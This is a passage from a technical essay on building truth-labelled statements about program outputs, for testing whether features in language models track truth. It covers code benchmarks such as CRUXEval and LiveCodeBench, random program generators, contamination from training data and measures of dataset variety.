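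For the 442 items in LiveCodeBench's second task, this risk is small. They use the example inputs printed in 181 problem descriptions, and thousands of contestants have worked on problems of this kind, so an error in an example would probably be noticed quickly. Jain and colleagues also excluded problems with more than one acceptable answer, for which "the correct answer is X" could be false even when X would pass. But the examples are meant to help people understand the problem, so they tend to be small. Anyone who wants harder statements has to choose new inputs, and the labels for those inputs depend on a reference solution.

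A solution can pass a set of tests and still be wrong. Jain and colleagues note that when another team added tests to HumanEval, a popular collection of programming exercises, some models' scores dropped by up to 8%. Programs that had counted as correct failed on inputs the original tests didn't cover.

Using programs written by a model would be even riskier. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of predicting test outputs, including running a solution written by a model. With an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, even the most common output of ten programs per item was right for only 75.5% of the 442 items, so about a quarter of the labels would have been wrong. Current models write much better code, so the error rate would be lower today, but the errors would still be concentrated on the hardest problems, where a researcher is least able to notice them.

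Han and colleagues also separated the items by whether the generated code was correct, this time using only problems from 2024. When the code failed on at least one test input, running it still gave the right output 39.4% of the time. A single matching output is therefore weak evidence that a solution is correct. Agreement among several independently written human solutions on a new input is better evidence, although different people do make the same mistakes.

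In the first task, faulty programs provide statements that distinguish what is true from what people would say. If the flawed program above is called `findPrimePairs`, a reader who trusts the name will expect it to return both pairs for 10, but it returns only one when run. LiveCodeBench contains few or no such statements because it started from correct solutions. However, contest websites have many rejected submissions, and Prenner and Robbes have already built a dataset of exceptions from such programs.

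### More languages and more kinds of claim

*CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends this material to 19 programming languages, with at least 600 functions in each and about 19,000 tests in total. An automated process translates the code, runs it and repairs it until the results match. Even if a translation is unfaithful, the label is correct as long as the statement is about the translated program and the label comes from running that program.

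The extra languages let a researcher check whether a candidate feature depends on Python's notation. If the feature separates true from false statements about Python functions but not about the same functions in Java, it probably does. The model could also be unable to follow the Java code. Xu and colleagues found that a model trained only on Python predicted at most 34.4% of the answers correctly in other languages, so a researcher should first measure the model's accuracy in the other language. The translations add few independent programs, since 19 versions of one function test much the same understanding.

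REval, the benchmark from *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, contains questions about single lines and variables as well as final outputs. These intermediate questions make it useful as truth data, because a claim about a variable early in the run requires fewer steps than a claim about the output of the same program. A researcher can therefore compare easy and hard statements about the same program, which is impossible with CRUXEval's single statement per function. A candidate feature that matches the labels early in the run but not later suggests that the model is no longer tracking the program's state correctly.

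### How well they serve as truth data

Both benchmarks are small, and LiveCodeBench is effectively smaller than its sample count. CRUXEval has 800 different functions with one input each, so its items are fairly independent. LiveCodeBench's 479 execution samples come from only 85 problems, or between five and six per problem. If a probe's errors on two samples from the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for grouped statements gives an effective sample size of about 144. Restricting the samples by date reduces the number further. Jain and colleagues had 188 execution samples and 254 test-output items left after they dropped everything from before September 2023.

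All of this material has also been public since early 2024. CRUXEval's answers appeared in January of that year. LiveCodeBench was meant to keep growing, and it did add programming problems, but the test-output items that Han and colleagues used in 2026 still ended on 1 April 2024. They note that the task has not been updated for recent models. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have seen any of these items in training, so the contest dates no longer protect against contamination for such models.

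The more serious limitation is that the items are easy. Gu and colleagues wanted items that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes, and they think a computer science graduate could do so. People do make mistakes on short functions, as the string-stripping example suggests. But on most of these items a careful programmer will give the same answer as the interpreter, so the labels cannot be used to separate "true" from "what people would say".

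Easy items are still useful at an earlier stage. If a candidate feature does no better than chance on statements that people and the model both judge correctly, then it represents neither "true" nor "what people would say", and the researcher can drop it. This could rule out many of the features that a consistency search finds, so that the harder programs are needed only for the rest.

The claims from CRUXEval are also narrow in subject, since almost all of them concern rearranging strings, lists and dictionaries. Gu and colleagues also tried prompting with Python's arithmetic and logical operators, but left out the resulting functions because most were either too simple or too heavy on calculation. The programs in LiveCodeBench are more varied because people wrote them to solve different problems, but they can keep descriptive names such as `findPrimePairs`, which let a model work out the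 answer from what the function is supposed to do. Renaming the functions and variables removes this shortcut without changing the outputs.

The simplest improvement is to keep the existing functions and run them on new inputs. Gu and colleagues inadvertently tested how much a model would gain from already knowing the functions. They trained Code Llama 34B on a mixture in which half the examples were the benchmark's functions with other inputs and the resulting outputs. Its accuracy on the benchmark's own inputs rose but levelled off below 70%, so the model evidently could not reliably predict a familiar function's output on an input it had not seen. A stronger model might learn more from the same exposure. New inputs also seldom make a 300-character function much harder to follow, so a researcher who wants statements beyond what people can judge needs different programs.

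## Generating new programs without limit

Researchers have used program generators to create output prediction tasks for more than a decade. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) generated short Python programs to test whether a small neural network could learn to predict their output. Their generator has two settings. Length sets the number of digits in the program's numbers, and nesting sets how many times the generator may combine operations. The operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication, assignment, if-statements and loops, but no loop may contain another loop. Every program ends by printing one whole number.

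The generator keeps a stack of finished pieces of code, each with its value. At every turn it picks an operation at random and fills in the operands. If the stack has anything on it, each operand has an even chance of coming from there, and otherwise it is a new random number. The generator works out the value of the result and puts the new piece on top of the stack. After the last turn it prints the top piece and discards the rest, so a piece that no later operation has used never reaches the program. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore say that their programs never contain dead code, meaning code with no effect on the output. But one of their sample programs is

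```python
print((((841 if 2076<7326 else 1869)*10) if 7827<317 else 7192))
```

Since 7827 is not less than 317, Python prints 7192 and never carries out the multiplication.

Zaremba and Sutskever also checked whether outputs were easy to guess. In 10,000 programs, 20.3% of outputs began with a 1, compared with 9% if all eleven possible first characters were equally common. They judged this bias too weak to explain the network's accuracy. But this check cannot detect answers that can be copied from the program. All four versions of the network, each trained differently, gave the right answer to the program above, 7192, which appears in the program's text. For `print((5997-738))`, which outputs 5259, all four were wrong, with answers between 5101 and 5249.

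The network, which had about 2.5 million parameters, learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. It predicted program outputs best when its training mixed easy programs with hard ones. These accuracies overstate the network's ability, because they count single characters and the network received the correct earlier digits before predicting the next one. Zaremba and Sutskever acknowledged that they did not know how much the network relied on memorization. They used a hash of each program's text to assign it to the training or test set, which kept identical programs out of both sets but still allowed nearly identical ones, such as `print(6652)` and `print(4849)`, to be split between them.

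### Sampling from a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules for replacing placeholders with code until no placeholders remain. This small one produces Python functions:

```
PROGRAM → def f(x): STEP STEP STEP return x
STEP    → x = EXPR
        | for _ in range(N): x = EXPR
        | if x % 2 == 0: x = EXPR else: x = EXPR
EXPR    → x + C | C - x | x * N | x % C
N       → a whole number from 2 to 9
C       → a whole number from 10 to 99
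```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, and the generator chooses among them at random. Suppose it picks a loop, then an if-statement, then a plain assignment, and fills in the rest as follows:

```python
def f(x):
    for _ in range(5): x = x * 3
    if x % 2 == 0: x = x + 58
    else: x = 91 - x
    x = x % 37
    return x
```

For an input of 4, the loop gives 972. This is even, so the next step adds 58 to make 1030, and the remainder on division by 37 is 31. For an input of 5, the loop gives 1215, which is odd, so the next step gives −1124, and the remainder is 23 in Python (it would be −14 in C). The statements "f(4) returns 31" and "f(5) returns 23" are therefore true, and swapping the outputs makes both false. The last step always gives a number below 37, so a false output of 95 would be a poor choice because a reader could reject it without following the rest of the program.

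Developers of compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, have used random programs to find bugs for over half a century, according to *MLIR-Smith* (2026). The standard generator for C is Csmith. If two compilers translate the same Csmith program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug, so nobody needs to know the right output in advance. This only works if the program has a single correct meaning, and C leaves the meaning of some code undefined, such as code that reads a variable before giving it a value (*K-CONFIG*, 2019). Csmith therefore builds a program one statement at a time, choosing only from the statements allowed at that point and analysing what it has written so far, according to *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025). Execution labels for C programs need the same care, or they could depend on the compiler.

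Csmith's users can choose which features of C appear, but their number and order are random, and much of the generated code is dead. Barany (2017), in *Liveness-Driven Random Program Generation*, considered this a problem because compilers delete dead code. His generator builds the program from the bottom up and tracks which values later code uses, so it calculates only results that are used. In a dataset for output prediction, dead code makes a program look harder than it is.

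*Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a collection of 50 task generators, includes one for output prediction. This generator writes Python functions in which every value has a known type, which helps prevent errors such as adding a number to a list. It runs the functions in a sandbox and records what they return. It rejects functions with trivially constant outputs, functions that return their input unchanged and runs that are too short.

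### Degenerate programs

The small grammar shows why a generator needs such filters. All but the last of these faults can occur under its rules:

| Fault | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Dead code | `x = x * 4`, then `if x % 2 == 0: ... else: ...` | `x` is always even, so the `else` branch never runs |
| Constant output | `for _ in range(5): x = x * 2`, then `x = x % 16` | `x` is now a multiple of 32, so the remainder is 0 for every input |
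| Output equal to the input | `for _ in range(4): x = 71 - x` | Each second subtraction undoes the one before |
| Idle loop | `for _ in range(9): x = x % 37` | Only the first pass can change `x` |
| Crash | `x = 50 - x`, then `x = 60 // x` | An input of 50 leads to division by zero (this needs an extra rule for division) |

None of these faults makes an execution label wrong. Even the crash could provide a true statement about an exception. But all of them except the crash let a model or a person judge a statement with less work than the program's length suggests.

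A researcher can find most of these faults by running each function on about 50 inputs. A function is of little use if its outputs are all the same or nearly all equal to its inputs. Recording which lines run shows which branches are unused, and recording `x` after every pass shows which loops do nothing. Some faults depend on the input. For example, `x = x % 83` changes numbers of 83 or more but leaves 4 unchanged. To see which parts of a program affect a particular statement, the researcher can change one constant at a time and rerun the program. Changing 91 to 92 in the sample program leaves f(4) at 31 but raises f(5) from 23 to 24, so a statement about f(4) does not test understanding of that branch.

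Filtering programs can introduce a clue about whether a statement is true. If a researcher discards every program that returns 0 but picks false outputs from a list that includes 0, every statement claiming an output of 0 will be false. The researcher can avoid this by picking false outputs from the real outputs of the remaining programs.

Generators can also have bugs. Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in the *REASONING GYM* library (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025). One task about powers leaves out the brackets around negative numbers, so the question shows −2², which usually means −4, but the stored answer is 4, the value of (−2)². Another task's scorer gives full marks to any answer that isn't empty. Sileo and colleagues point out that their check doesn't rank libraries fairly, since they had already corrected the same kinds of mistakes in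 their own.

The first of these defects arises because the generator calculates the answer separately from the text it displays. Zaremba and Sutskever's generator also computes values as it assembles the code, so it could in principle have the same defect. The remedy is to run the exact text given to the model and use that result, instead of the generator's own value, to label the statement.

### Programs written by a language model

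Grammar-made programs rarely resemble code that people write for a purpose. To get more natural programs, a researcher can prompt a language model with examples or topics, run what it writes and discard whatever fails, as Gu and colleagues did for CRUXEval. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses no outside training data. Its model proposes coding tasks and learns by solving them. A Python executor checks whether each task is valid and whether the model's answer is right. The researchers also ban certain Python modules from the proposed programs. Such a ban can exclude random numbers, the clock and the file system, which can make a program's output vary between runs.

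In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) started from about 12,200 programming contest problems. They had two models write ten solutions to each, and kept up to four correct solutions per model. They paired every solution with the example inputs from its problem, which gave about 143,000 output prediction tasks. But all correct solutions to a problem print the same output on the same input, so up to eight of these tasks have the same answer. With at most eight solutions per problem and usually between one and four inputs, the 143,000 tasks cover only between about 18,000 and 49,000 different combinations of problem and input.

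Maimon and colleagues kept only correct solutions, which made sense because they wanted their models to become better programmers. Someone collecting statements about what a program returns would keep incorrect solutions too, because a faulty program's true output can differ from the output people expect.

Models tend to repeat themselves, as Gu and colleagues found when they kept the examples in their prompt fixed. Human-written code isn't necessarily more complex than generated code. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) used about 165 programs from each of three sources. At the median, the human-written programs were less complex on all three measures than those language models had translated from contest solutions, and programs from a grammar-based generator were the most complex.

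### Altering existing programs and inputs

The easiest way to get a new statement is to run an existing program on a new input. Maimon and colleagues did this to build a much larger dataset for the first stage of their training. They took some 30 million Python functions from public repositories and created inputs by prompting a language model and by fuzzing (trying random or randomly changed values). They then ran the functions and dropped any run with more than 10,000 recorded events or more than a megabyte of trace. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier project, CodeI/O, that likewise turned large collections of code into tasks of predicting an output from an input, or a possible input from an output.

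A high rejection rate hardly matters with so many functions to start from, but it can be a problem for a small set of difficult programs. In one part of their benchmark, Chen, Bucur and colleagues began with 282 hard contest programs. Only 79 met their requirements for language and input, among others, and 22 remained after they checked that the programs ran reliably and reached the chosen points in the code. New inputs must also satisfy the constraints of the original problem. A program written for sorted lists may return nonsense on an unsorted one, and although the execution label would still be correct, the statement would describe behaviour that nobody intended.

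A researcher can also alter the program. Tools for testing compilers do this in ways that should not change the output. *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) mentions two such tools, Orion and Hermes. Orion deletes statements from parts of a program that do not run, and Hermes inserts code into parts that do. Orion's deletions are sure to preserve the output only for inputs on which the deleted statements would not run. Deleting the `else` branch of the sample program would leave f(4) at 31 but change f(5), so a researcher has to rerun the altered program before using it with another input.

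Other alterations are meant to change the result. One of the generators in *Reasoning Core* edits the syntax tree of a working program, the branching structure Python builds from the text, to make the program fail in a particular way. It then runs the edited program and records whether it fails and with which exception. The working and edited programs look almost identical, so they make a good pair for statements about crashes.

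A small edit to a program can make its new output impossible to guess from the old output, but it hardly changes what a reader has to understand. A thousand versions of the sample program with different constants all involve repeated multiplication, a check for even numbers and a remainder.

### How unlimited the supply is

Stojanovski and colleagues describe the data from *Reasoning Gym* as "virtually infinite" and claim that no two generated instances are identical. This cannot be literally true of every task. With its default settings, the task of finding a number's prime factors uses numbers from 2 to 1,000, so it has 999 different questions, and any thousand of them must include a repeat. If a generator draws $n$ times from $N$ equally likely instances, the expected number of identical pairs is

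$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2N}$$

For a thousand questions about prime factors, this is 500.

Program templates usually allow far more instances. A template is a piece of code in which some names or constants are left open, such as this one:

```python
def f(x): return ((x * A + B) % C * D + E) % F
```

If each of the six capital letters stands for a number from 1 to 100, there are $100^6 = 10^{12}$ different programs, so the supply is practically unlimited. A million draws would contain about 0.5 identical pairs on average, and the chance of any repeat is about 39%.

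All million programs, however, multiply, add and take a remainder, and then do so again. The output is always between 0 and 99. In about 10,000 of the programs `F` is 1, so they return 0 for every input. These programs alone form about 50 million pairs that differ in text but not in behaviour. A filter for constant outputs would remove them, but the remaining programs would still all use the same sequence of operations.

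Repeats can also be much more common than the formula suggests, because few generators produce every program equally often. If program $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of identical pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$$

The small grammar above can produce about $5 \times 10^{14}$ programs. If all were equally likely, a million draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. But if the generator chooses evenly among the alternatives at each placeholder, short programs are far more likely than long ones. For example, a program made of three plain multiplications by given numbers has a probability of one in 885,000. The chance that two draws are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all programs, is then about $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$, so a million draws contain about 970 identical pairs. Repeats are easy to remove, but they are a sign that the sample is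 concentrated on a small part of what the grammar allows.

With the constants left out, `EXPR` has four forms and `STEP` has 24, so the grammar's $5 \times 10^{14}$ programs come from only $24^3 = 13{,}824$ templates.

### Measuring variety

One simple measure of variety starts by sorting the programs into groups of similar ones. If group $g$ contains a share $s_g$ of the programs, the effective number of groups is

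$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_g s_g^2}$$

With 100 groups of equal size, $D$ is 100. If one group contains half the programs and the other 99 divide the rest equally, $D$ is only about 4. $D$ is more informative than the number of groups, because a hundred rare templates add little to a dataset that consists mostly of one template.

The result depends on what counts as similar. Grouping programs by template is easy, since a script can replace every name and constant with a placeholder and compare the texts. But two texts can differ even when the computation is the same. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026), the generator builds a program's structure and then prints it in one of three styles, with either ordinary keywords or meaningless ones such as `v_xkqm`, so one structure can appear as at least six different texts.

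Grouping by behaviour avoids this problem. A researcher runs every function on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs. However, this merges programs that reach the same result in different ways, such as two sorting methods. A finer grouping compares the sequence of operations in each run. It distinguishes the sorting methods but also separates two runs that differ only in how often a loop repeats, unless the researcher first collapses the repetitions. No single grouping is right, so it seems sensible to report the effective number under all three.

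For testing truth-like features, the most important difference between programs is in the mistakes they lead a probe to make. The formula for statements about the same program also applies to statements from the same template. If a million statements share one template and the correlation between a probe's errors on any two of them is only 0.01, they provide about as much information as 100 independent statements, and generating another million would add almost nothing. If the million statements instead come from 1,000 templates, with 1,000 statements from each, the same correlation within templates and none between them, they provide about as much information as 91,000 independent statements.

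More variety therefore requires more templates, or generators that build each program's structure from scratch. Sileo and colleagues aim for the second, varying the structure of their problems as well as the wording. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes the generators themselves, each with its own code for checking answers, so the number of templates grows along with the number of instances. Models may repeat themselves when writing generators, too, so the generators need the same measurements.

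Testing a probe on templates left out of its training set is also a direct test of whether the training templates are varied enough. If accuracy falls sharply on the new templates, the probe has probably learned something specific to the old ones. Templates from one grammar still share its rules and patterns, so a harder test is to train the probe on programs generated from a grammar and evaluate it on programs that people or language models wrote.

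## What fresh generation does and does not protect against

Training can prepare a language model for a test item in three ways. The model may have seen the item itself, with the program, input and output together (item exposure). It may have seen the program with other inputs (program exposure). Or it may have been trained to predict the outputs of different programs (task training).

For example, a web page that quotes CRUXEval's string-stripping function and notes that it returns `"xxxxaa"` for `"xxxxaaee"` causes item exposure. A tutorial that runs the same function on `"banana"` causes program exposure. Training on a million worked examples of other string functions is task training. Only item and program exposure count as contamination, which is the presence of a test item, or something close to it, in the training data.

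Researchers who want fresh items can use problems published after the model's training data ends, run old programs on new inputs, or generate new programs:

| What is new | Item exposure | Program exposure | Task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication date | removed, if the problem is original | removed, if the problem is original | remains |
| Input | mostly removed | remains | remains |
| Program | mostly removed | removed | remains |

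A new input doesn't fully remove item exposure because the old output may still be correct for it. The stripping function also returns `"xxxxaa"` for `"xxxxaae"`, so a model that had memorised the published output would be right on both inputs. The researcher can avoid this by choosing a new input whose output differs from the published one, but that isn't always possible if the function returns only True or False.

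A new program can still have a known answer. The prime-pairs problem in LiveCodeBench has one correct answer for `n` = 10, so every correct solution returns it, even a newly written one. Programs generated from a grammar rarely have this weakness, because nobody has published what they compute.

### Scores that fall after the training data ends

Scores on LiveCodeBench show how much contamination can matter. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on problems published in different months. A 33-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. OpenAI says GPT-4o's training data ends in November 2023, and the model did worse on problems published after October 2023. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

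The DeepSeek base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, had the largest drop. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. The contest problems were therefore probably in its pretraining data, and every model built on it would also have been exposed to them.

The drops for DeepSeek and GPT-4o appear when the models write programs and when they predict test outputs from a problem description. For DeepSeek, they also appear when it repairs faulty programs and when it predicts what a given program returns, which is the task closest to execution labels. Test output prediction is especially vulnerable to item exposure because its inputs are the examples that LeetCode prints with their answers. Knowing the problem can still help when the model is given the program, because all the programs are correct solutions.

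Greater difficulty is a poor explanation for why DeepSeek and GPT-4o did worse on later problems. If the later problems had been harder, every model should have done worse on them, but GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and Mistral Large showed no drastic change from month to month. GPT-4 Turbo is the best comparison because its training data ended in April 2023, before any of the problems appeared. The falls for DeepSeek and GPT-4o also began in different months, each close to the model's own release or cutoff date. Greater difficulty could account for some of Codestral's fall of 8.2 percentage points, which is smaller and comes from comparing only two periods.

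DeepSeek's developers had noticed higher scores on the LeetCode contests of July and August, and they acknowledged that contamination was possible. On AtCoder problems, however, scores were fairly stable throughout, with the possible exception of May and June. An item that predates the cutoff is therefore not necessarily contaminated, though a date after the cutoff is good evidence that the model has not seen the item.

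Filtering by date also shrinks a benchmark quickly. To keep the risk of contamination low, Han and colleagues restricted one comparison to test-output items from January to April 2024, which left 76 of the 442. With 76 items and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about five percentage points.

### Rewriting programs without changing what they do

Dates can't be used this way with CRUXEval because all 800 functions became public at once. Researchers have instead altered the items and measured how much accuracy falls. A model that works out the output should still get it right after most behaviour-preserving rewrites, but one that recalls the output from the published text may not.

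Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on both new inputs and rewritten code. For 684 of the functions, they made ten new inputs each by changing the original values but keeping their types. They also rewrote the functions by swapping operands and blocks of code, turning for-loops into while-loops and inserting dead code. In a separate test, they renamed all the variables, using names that are common in large Python projects. These are the percentages of correct outputs for the three commercial models and the Nvidia model Nemotron 14B:

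| Model | Original | New inputs | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 66.1 |

(The first column covers all 800 functions. On the 684 functions with new inputs, the original scores were at most 1.4 points lower.)

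New inputs made little difference to most models. The 11 open models lost an average of 1.1 points, so memorised outputs can't account for much of their scores. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, lost about 20 points on new inputs and 23 on rewritten code. These drops may not be due to memorisation, because its score on the original items fell almost as far, to 76.2%, when Spiess and colleagues changed only the prompt, telling the model to pay attention to types and to report exceptions. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.0% on the new inputs, so the gap between old and new items disappeared.

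Perhaps GPT-5.2 had memorised the answers together with the benchmark's own prompt, and could recall them only when the whole text matched. Its real ability under these conditions would then be around 76% to 80%. But different settings could also explain the gap, for example if the run that scored 99% let the model reason for longer. Spiess and colleagues describe the result as brittleness and do not settle on a cause. They found that the new prompt led GPT-5.2 to wrongly predict exceptions in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which explains only a small part of the fall.

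Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, rewrote programs from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench in five ways. They report that accuracy fell by up to 70 points and conclude that even the best models lack a stable understanding of code. The largest falls came from loop unrolling, which takes the last one or two passes out of a loop and writes them after it. On LiveCodeBench, this lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%.

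These figures are probably misleading. After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score on both benchmarks, whether they started at 24% or at 100%. Weak and strong models are unlikely to be equally fragile. A simpler explanation is that only about three in ten programs could be unrolled and the reported rates count the rest as failures. If so, Gemini 3 may have got nearly every unrolled program right.

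Variable renaming applies to almost any program, so its results are easier to interpret. In one example, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed a variable from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, and two coding models that had reached the right output for the original program (one of them after a correction) failed on the renamed version. But across each full benchmark, renaming increased the scores of eight of the nine models. Some of the increase may come from extra chances, because each program had up to two renamed versions and one correct answer may have been enough.

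The two studies also report different results for the same models. GPT-5.2 scored 99.2% on the original CRUXEval items in the study by Spiess and colleagues and 86.0% in the one by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska. Renaming lowered its score by 23 points in the first study but not at all in the second. Gemini 3 showed the reverse pattern, losing less than one point in the first and more than ten in the second. Differences in prompts and scoring evidently affect the results at least as much as the rewrites do, so neither study can establish how much of CRUXEval the newest models had memorised.

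Even a well-measured fall would be ambiguous, because rewriting can make a program harder to follow. Dead code adds text to read, and `eAJMfVcq` probably takes up more tokens than `arr`. A researcher can control for this by applying the same rewrites to newly generated programs of similar difficulty. If $A$ is the accuracy before rewriting and $A'$ the accuracy after it, the part of the fall that comes from exposure to the published text is roughly

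$$(A_{\text{published}} - A'_{\text{published}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - A'_{\text{new}})$$

If rewriting cost 23 points on published programs and 5 on new ones, exposure would account for about 18.

Errors on new inputs also cluster strongly by program. GPT-5.2 got all ten new inputs right for 56.1% of the functions. With an accuracy of 79.6%, it would have done so for only about 10% of them if its errors had been independent.

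### Training on execution itself

Some developers now deliberately train models to follow code, and new test items don't remove the effect of that training. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (*CWM*, 2025) trained the Code World Model to predict the values of variables line by line, using traces of more than 120 million Python functions.

To measure what the traces contributed, the team trained several smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same 6 trillion tokens, then varied the mixture for another trillion. Including traces raised the share of CRUXEval outputs predicted correctly from 44.6% to 73.9%.

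Other abilities improved much less. When the model had to find an input that leads to a given output, its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 51.5%. Its success at fixing real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them. The traces therefore mainly taught the model to follow a program forwards, as the interpreter does. The small gain on inputs is also weak evidence against item exposure as the cause, since a model that had memorised pairs of inputs and outputs could have used them in both directions. (It is weak because models can often recall a fact in only one direction.)

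Maimon and colleagues had a language model turn execution traces into plain-language explanations, then added these to the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on chosen examples. With the explanations, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 37.5% to 68.0% on CRUXEval outputs, and a 7-billion-parameter version improved from 48.5% to 75.5%. The smaller model with this training did much better than the larger one without it.

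Maimon and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it correctly predicted the output of a contest program. They then tested models on predicting the outputs of their own solutions to two sets of contest problems. Meta's official release of the Code World Model predicted 57.7% of the outputs correctly on one set and 68.6% on the other. A version trained specifically to predict outputs scored 85.0% and 88.6%.

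Another test used solutions written by Qwen3-32B, a model that had not supplied any of the training programs, and the paper's version of the Code World Model still predicted 86.1% of the outputs correctly. Some of these outputs were easier to predict because the programs ran on the example inputs from the problem descriptions, for which the correct outputs are public. But the official release had the same advantage in the comparison on self-written programs, so the public outputs are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

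A model may predict the output of new programs accurately because it was trained on millions of similar ones. This is a problem when comparing the general abilities of two models, since a difference in scores may only reflect how much execution data each developer used. It is a smaller problem when the goal is to obtain truth labels.

### Why memorised items are useless for choosing "true"

Memorised items inflate the score on an ordinary benchmark, but they make truth labels uninformative. "What the training text said" can be a truth-like feature, because a text that gives a function's output as 7 also implies that the statement "this function does not return 7" is false. Suppose the model has read that the stripping function returns `"xxxxaa"` for `"xxxxaaee"`. Both "true" and "what the training text said" then mark that statement as true and the statement that it returns `"xxxx"` as false.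 The execution label agrees with both features, so a researcher can't use it to tell them apart.

The features for "true" and "what the training text said" differ on a new program whose output nobody has published. The model has no text to recall, so the "training text" feature should match the label no better than chance. The "true" feature can still match it if the model can work out the output.

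A dataset that mixes memorised and new items can hide this difference. If the model has memorised a share $m$ of the items, a feature that only reflects the training text is right on all of those and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is

$$m + \frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1+m}{2}$$

If 60% of the items are memorised and the rest are guessed at chance, accuracy is 80%, which could easily be mistaken for an imperfect representation of truth. A researcher who doesn't know which items the model has memorised can't correct for this. It is less of a problem if the model has seen the programs before, as long as the outputs are new, because the model still has to work them out.

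A model trained on the task also does not know a new program's output until it computes it. This training may even be necessary, because no feature can reliably match the label on outputs that the model has not worked out, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter model got more than half of the CRUXEval outputs wrong without traces.

A capable model can fail because it is unfamiliar with the kind of answer a task requires. Spiess and colleagues collected inputs that make CRUXEval functions raise exceptions and used the benchmark's usual prompt, which doesn't mention exceptions. GPT-5.2 named the right exception 14.8% of the time with that prompt, and 80.6% of the time after they added an instruction and one example about exceptions.

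Using new programs does not fix one problem that training on execution traces creates for truth labels. An interpreter produces the traces, so they are almost always right. A model trained on millions of them may represent "what an execution trace would show", and this feature matches "true" on any correctly labelled statement about what a program does, even when the program is new. To separate the two features, a researcher needs true and false statements about something other than code.

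### Keeping items fresh

A dataset protects against contamination only if the researcher generates it after the model's training ends. Developers often give a cutoff date for their data, but later stages of training may use newer text. Jain and colleagues use the release date when a developer has not published a cutoff. The safest choice is to download an open model before generating the items, since the downloaded copy can't change. Probing requires access to a model's activations, so most researchers will have a downloaded copy anyway. Commercial models behind an online interface can change without notice, and every question sent to one gives the provider a copy of the item.

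The seed also has to stay private. A seed is the number from which a program generator starts its random choices, so the same generator with the same seed always produces the same programs. If the generator is public and the seed is a common choice such as 0 or 42, someone else may already have produced the same items and used them for training. A long random seed makes this practically impossible, unless the generator can produce so few programs that different seeds produce many of the same ones.

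Secrecy makes it harder for others to check the work, but the researcher can address this by publishing a hash of the seed on the day of generation. If the seed is a long random number, nobody can recover it from the hash. When the researcher later releases the seed, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash, regenerate the items and check that nobody chose them by hand.

The next step is to remove near-duplicates, both within the new dataset and between it and published code. A common measure of similarity treats each text as a set of short word sequences and divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

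$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two programs that share 40 sequences out of 60 have a similarity of 0.67. Comparing every pair in a large collection would take too long, so developers use MinHash to reduce each text to a short list of numbers and estimate similarity from those lists. For one of its training datasets, *CWM* describes removing records of software-repair work until every remaining pair from the same project had a similarity below 0.5.

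Text-similarity filters miss copies with different variable names, and Jain and colleagues note that simple rephrasing can evade them. Grouping the programs by template and behaviour, as is done to measure variety, catches many of these copies. Researchers usually can't search the model's training data, so they have to compare the programs with public benchmarks and code collections.

Once items are public, researchers should use them only to repeat old experiments or to test models that finished training before the items were published. Testing later models requires a new batch. A generator can produce one from a new seed with some computing time, while researchers who use contest problems have to wait for new contests and make do with small samples.

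Retired items can still be used to test for contamination. If an old, published batch and a new one come from the same generator with the same settings, they should be equally difficult, so differences in difficulty don't complicate the comparison as they do with LiveCodeBench. With 1,000 independent items in each batch and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points. A model that scores five points higher on the published batch has probably seen some of it.

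## Setting difficulty beyond mental execution but within the model's reach

Even a new, correctly labelled statement helps in choosing among truth-like features only if the model can work out the code's output and a person cannot do so unaided.

To write programs that people cannot run in their heads but whose output the model can still predict, the researcher has to find changes that add more difficulty for people than for the model, and then test both. Lengthening programs is not enough, because a longer program is usually harder for the model as well.

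### Five ways to make a program harder

This function repeatedly updates four digits:

```python
def g(a, b, c, d):
    for i in range(6):
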